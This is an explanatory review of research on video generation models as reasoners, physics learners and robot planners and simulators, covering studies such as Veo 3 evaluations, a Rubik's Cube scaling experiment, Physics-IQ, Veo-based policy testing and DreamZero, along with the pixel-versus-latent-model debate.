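The two studies of Veo 3 agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that it could do short visual tasks but made errors on harder ones. Wiedemer and colleagues asked whether the model had an ability at all, while Guo, Chen and colleagues asked whether it was reliable, which matters more for real-world decisions.

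However, the failures in MME-CoF do not set a firm upper limit on how well video models can reason, because some may come from the wording of the instructions. Wiedemer and colleagues found that wording alone could change Veo 3's first-try success rate on the symmetry task by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Veo 3 is also a model from mid-2025, and neither study covers the video models of late 2026.

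### A Rubik's Cube with hidden sides

Another weakness of tests on commercial models is that outsiders do not know what data the models were trained on. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* by training their own. They chose a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, seen from a fixed angle that shows three of its six sides, a problem in which a good-looking video can easily be wrong.

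Each video starts with a solved cube. The model receives that first picture and a list of nine turns, and has to generate a video of the cube making those turns. Every turn moves some stickers out of view and brings others into view, so the model has to keep track of the hidden colors. The starting position and the turns determine every later position, so a program can check the video. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers have the right color.

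Guo, Wu and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on as many as 8 million computer-generated clips. After 3.14 petaflop-days of computation (one petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), the largest model got 83.7% of frames right. It generated each video in order, basing each moment on the ones before. Models that generated the whole video at once did not get all nine positions right in any test video.

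The models learned to draw a cube long before they could keep track of its colors as it was turned. One model with 270 million parameters produced a convincing cube early in training but needed about 17 times as much computation to get all the visible colors right after four turns. A person judging by eye, as Yang said people mostly did in 2024, could easily have missed the wrong colors.

Loss, the usual measure of training progress, could also be misleading. It measures the size of a model's errors on the quantity it learns to predict, and researchers often take a lower loss to mean a better model. After training on 1.5 million clips, the largest model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters, but got only 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Within a single model, accuracy generally did rise as loss fell. But loss was unreliable for comparing models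 of different sizes, as researchers do when they argue that scaling works. The encouraging results for Genie, for example, were mostly about its loss.

More data also helped less and less. For a model with 120 million parameters, increasing the training data from 5 million clips to 8 million raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.3%. Larger models did better, but Guo, Wu and colleagues projected that reaching 98% would take far more computation than they had used. Their projections varied too widely to give a reliable estimate of how much.

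#### The same puzzle in symbols

The researchers then gave two small networks the same problem as a list of sticker colors instead of pictures. Half the cube was still hidden, and they made the problem harder by asking for 20 turns instead of nine. These networks had about 2.8 million parameters, less than 1/300 as many as the largest video model. After the last turn, the better network got the visible colors right 99.9% of the time, and the other did so 94% of the time. Even the network that needed more computation used about 1/400 as much as the largest video model, not counting the language encoder that both kinds of model relied on.

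The rules of the cube are therefore easy to learn, and most of the difficulty comes from learning them through video. When Guo, Wu and colleagues showed a video model all six sides, its accuracy rose sharply, which means much of the difficulty lay in remembering the sides it could not see. UniSim had a similar problem with the apple in the closed drawer.

This result supports Levine's view that the form of the data matters, since the list of colors contains exactly what the task requires. It also weakens the position paper's suggestion that video could serve as a general medium for computation. When people can write a problem down in symbols, solving it by generating pictures can take a great deal of computation.

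But the experiment does not test the paper's central claim about internet video. All of these video models were trained from scratch on only synthetic clips of one toy, so they lacked the broad training that Yang, Schuurmans and their colleagues thought would make video models useful. None had more than 1 billion parameters.

The two approaches also worked well together. Guo, Wu and colleagues trained a video model with 20 million parameters to predict the cube's sticker colors as well as the pictures, and to use its color predictions while generating the video. With the same 3 million training clips, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A video model with 550 million parameters and no color predictions reached about the same accuracy, but used 30 times as much computation. However, somebody had to decide in advance that sticker colors were what mattered. That is simple for a cube, but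 nobody has a comparable list for a kitchen, and the position paper had recommended video for situations that are hard to write down.

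## Video models as robot planners and simulators since 2024

A program can check a generated cube by its sticker colors, but a robot also needs a model that correctly predicts how objects fall, slide and collide. Yang, Schuurmans and their colleagues expected video models to learn much of this physics from footage.

### Whether video teaches physics

In November 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Technion tested this expectation in an artificial world whose laws they knew exactly. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, they made simple videos of three events: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling in an arc. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, so no other footage could affect the results. Each model received three frames, which are enough to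 work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

For balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range, the models were almost perfect. In the constant-speed test, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the true videos measured in the same way. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error there. A smaller model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 as the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

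The errors suggest that the models were copying the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball turn around for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

Models did much better when the training data surrounded the new case. If the missing speeds lay between speeds a model had seen, the errors shrank as the gap narrowed. Kang and colleagues also tried busier scenes, each with a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which makes 70 possible combinations. A model trained on six combinations produced physically implausible videos in 67% of tests on new combinations. Training on 60 combinations cut this to 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, but in the simpler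 tests, adding videos alone had done little.

These results partly support the position paper, because variety seems to be what helped and internet video is extremely varied. But a robot can easily end up in one of the gaps the paper acknowledged. None of these models had learned from internet video, so the experiment cannot show how much such broad training would help.

Physics-IQ uses real footage to test broadly trained models. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the beginning of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means the generated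 video matches the real one as well as the two real takes match each other. The best of eight models scored 29.5, and scores were unrelated to how realistic the models' videos looked.

Scores have risen since then. In June 2026, *GEOPHYS* (2026) reported a score of 50.1 for the 24-billion-parameter model MAGI-1. The same month, *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) introduced a corrected version of the test with better prompts and cleaner measurements. That October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported scores between 29 and 45 on the corrected version for several models with extra physics training. Some of the progress may be specific to the test, because developers now target Physics-IQ.

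*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from 2023 to 2025 on 1,232 real clips. It added noise to each clip, played forward and backward, and measured how well each model could remove it, rather than having the models generate video. A model that has learned which way events run should do better on the forward version. The best model did so for 58.9% of clips, compared with 50% for guessing and 79.1% for people asked to spot the reversed clip. That model did no better on clips with an obvious cause and effect than on other clips, so it may have learned how forward motion usually looks without learning what causes what. Larger and newer models generally ranked higher. The method can't be used on closed models such as Veo because it requires access to a model's internal parameters.

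### Testing robots inside generated video

A simulator with imperfect physics can still be useful if its mistakes don't change the answer to the question being asked. Finding out which of two policies is better, for example, may not require every collision to be right. The position paper named policy testing as the most immediate use of video simulators. Real-world tests are slow and expensive, and conventional simulators need somebody to build each object in software. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional simulators also model cloth and other soft objects poorly.

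In December 2025, a group at Google DeepMind that included Sherry Yang and Yilun Du tested policies in a version of Veo 2 with extra training on robot recordings. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, described a loop that works as follows:

1. Four cameras around a real two-armed robot photograph the starting scene.
2. The policy receives these images and a written instruction, and chooses the robot's next movements.
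3. Veo generates what all four cameras would see as the arms make those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses again. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the robot completed the task.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini policy in the Veo simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. Versions that succeeded more often in the simulator also succeeded more often in reality, but the simulated success rates were too low overall. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose between two policies, but not to estimate how often the chosen one will fail.

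The team also used an image editor to add things to the starting scene, such as a colored cloth, a large stuffed animal or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. It then built the same scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and stuffed animals the least. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, but this is based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

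Yang, Julian Quevedo and others worked on a similar system, *WorldGym* (2025), in which a vision-language model judges the generated videos, so no person needs to watch them. They too reported a high correlation with real success rates. WorldArena, the system in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, also uses an automatic judge. Across eight policies and 4,188 generated rollouts, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those of RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. But correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

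#### Looking for dangerous behavior

Generated video is especially attractive for safety tests, because testing whether a real robot will hit someone's hand could injure that person. The Gemini Robotics Team created scenes containing a hazard and paired them with instructions that didn't mention it. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand near the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

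A filter that checks the instruction text could not have caught either problem, because both instructions sound harmless and the danger appears only once the policy starts to move. The simulator is therefore useful for finding problems, but much less so for showing that a robot is safe. The team gave examples but did not report how many dangers the simulator missed. It also listed contact with small objects among the simulator's weaknesses, and many accidents involve contact.

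A conventional simulator can also report how hard a gripper is pressing on a hand, which a video does not show. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that built world models of various kinds. Only six offered a way to look up objects' states or physical properties while the model was running. The count leaves out Genie 2 and Genie 3 because Google DeepMind released them without formal papers.

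### Planning and acting with one model

UniPi generated a video first and then worked out the movements, while a world action model predicts both together. The best-documented example is DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (February 2026). Most of the team worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, but it also included Yilun Du, who had helped create UniPi.

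Ye and colleagues describe the relation between the two designs with a formula, which in simplified form is

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video).

UniPi uses a separate model for each factor on the right-hand side, while DreamZero uses one network for the whole left-hand side and removes noise from the video and actions at the same time. Ye and colleagues expected this to make the actions match the video more closely. They started from Wan2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, so DreamZero had broad training on web video before it was trained on robot data.

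DreamZero plans up to 1.6 seconds at a time. While the robot carries out one set of movements, the model computes the next. It then replaces its predicted frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors don't build up as they would in a long generated video. Unlike UniPi, it can also replan if a block slips.

Ye and colleagues compared it with vision-language-action models, the usual design for general-purpose robot policies. These models turn images and an instruction into movements, and their background knowledge comes mostly from still images and text. Both comparison models, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. The "Progress" scores in the table include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

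| Test | DreamZero | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks (progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks (progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks (progress) | 49% | 33% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks (fully completed) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Even on familiar tasks, the two-armed robot worked in places and with objects that were not in the training data. New tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. DreamZero's lead is large, but it still left more than three-quarters of the new tasks unfinished on the one-armed robot. The lead also shrank when all the models received 12 to 40 hours of practice data for one job. DreamZero was then clearly better than the others at packing fruit, but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables. Video training therefore seems to help most when a robot has few examples of its task.

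Most of DreamZero's failures began when the model generated video of the wrong action, which the robot then faithfully carried out. This fits the hope expressed in the position paper that better video generation would lead directly to better robots, and that people could find a model's mistakes by watching its predictions.

Neither baseline generates video, so the comparison does not show that predicting video and actions together is better than planning in video first. Some researchers still prefer two stages. A 2026 project at MIT CSAIL generates a video plan and then recovers the actions with a new kind of inverse dynamics model. This model's advantage over simpler ones grew with the number of robot joints.

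### Pixels or a compact state

The position paper conceded that world models used for planning might not need to be video models. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who has led research groups at Meta and New York University, has argued for years against using video models for this purpose. Anirudha Majumdar, a Princeton roboticist who worked on the Veo simulator, sets out both sides of the debate in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (2026).

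LeCun argues that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and useless. A robot waiting for a visitor may need to know that someone is about to come through the door, but not exactly what the person's face will look like. LeCun instead proposes a type of latent state model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact summary of the scene. V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, learns by predicting summaries of the hidden parts of a clip. A further version also takes in a robot's actions, so a planner can try different action sequences in the model and choose the best one.

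Majumdar used to find this convincing, but his work with Veo changed his mind about the near future. He points out that predicting the next frame is a clear task, unlike "predict whatever is predictable." A badly designed JEPA can make perfect predictions by converting every scene into the same number, which contains no information about the scene. Even if that is avoided, the features that are easiest to predict may not be the ones useful for a robot. Video also has practical advantages. Other models can check it for mistakes, and because most robot policies take images as input, a simulator for testing them has to produce images. But he thinks the main advantage is commercial, because film and social media companies will pay for better video models whether or not they are useful for robots.

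LeCun's side replies that similar methods have already worked for still images. DINO, a vision model trained in much the same way, produces features useful for many tasks, including outlining objects and judging depth. The argument for leaving out detail also gets stronger as plans get longer, because predicting every pixel may be feasible for ten seconds but is probably a waste of effort for an hour. Majumdar accepts this, and expects video models to dominate robotics for two or three years and JEPAs to become a critical part of the field within about five.

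DreamZero provides some evidence for each side. Its results suggest that training on video generation gives a robot useful knowledge. But the fastest version learned to choose its movements while the predicted video was still mostly noise, with what Ye and colleagues call minimal loss of performance. A robot can apparently benefit from a video model without waiting for a finished video. Ye and colleagues did not test DreamZero against V-JEPA 2 on the same robot, which would compare the two approaches more directly.

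Researchers have also started to combine video generators with latent world models. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes how to use V-JEPA 2 to assess generated video. V-JEPA 2 predicts how a scene should continue, and a large difference between its prediction and the generated video suggests that the video shows something impossible. When *GEOPHYS* used this method to pick the best of 16 videos from MAGI-1, the Physics-IQ score rose from 50.1 to 62.3. This suggests that V-JEPA 2 has learned something about physics that MAGI-1 does not reliably use.

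Part of the gain may come from the chosen videos containing less than half as much movement, since a scene where little happens is easy to predict. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's prediction errors to train an interactive video model, filters out nearly motionless videos for this reason.

### Which of the 2024 difficulties have eased

Speed has improved most. A version of UniPi took 8.14 seconds to produce each plan. DreamZero at first took 5.7 seconds, which Ye and colleagues reduced to 0.15 seconds, or about seven plans per second. They did this partly by cutting denoising steps from 16 to one, and partly by using Nvidia's GB200 chips, which many laboratories cannot afford.

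Missing labels are also less of an obstacle. Gemini models, for example, wrote the video descriptions used to train Veo, a job people had often done by hand. Footage without recorded movements has also become more useful. In separate tests, Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people and 20 minutes of video of another robot doing tasks that were new to it. The videos had no action labels, but DreamZero's progress on those tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms. However, it had already learned from about 500 hours of recordings of people steering the robot by remote control.

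There is less evidence that memory has improved. Majumdar wrote in early 2026 that robot video models had difficulty producing realistic video beyond 20 to 30 seconds. Some specialized simulators now run for minutes, but a long video can look stable even if the model no longer retains information about what was in a drawer. DreamZero can use earlier camera images, but Ye and colleagues did not test it on tasks that require memory.

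Objects still appear and vanish without cause in generated videos. The Gemini Robotics Team showed an example in which an object appeared while the robot's gripper was touching something else, and Majumdar wrote that all robot video models had this problem. It does less harm in a planner such as DreamZero, because new camera images soon correct the mistake. A simulator has no real images to correct it, so one vanished object can spoil the rest of a test.

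One possible solution is to have a game engine or another program keep track of the world and use the video model only to draw it, as in the systems described in *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A cup then stays in the drawer because the program has a record of it. But as with the cube's sticker colors, somebody, or an AI system that writes code, has to decide what the program should track.
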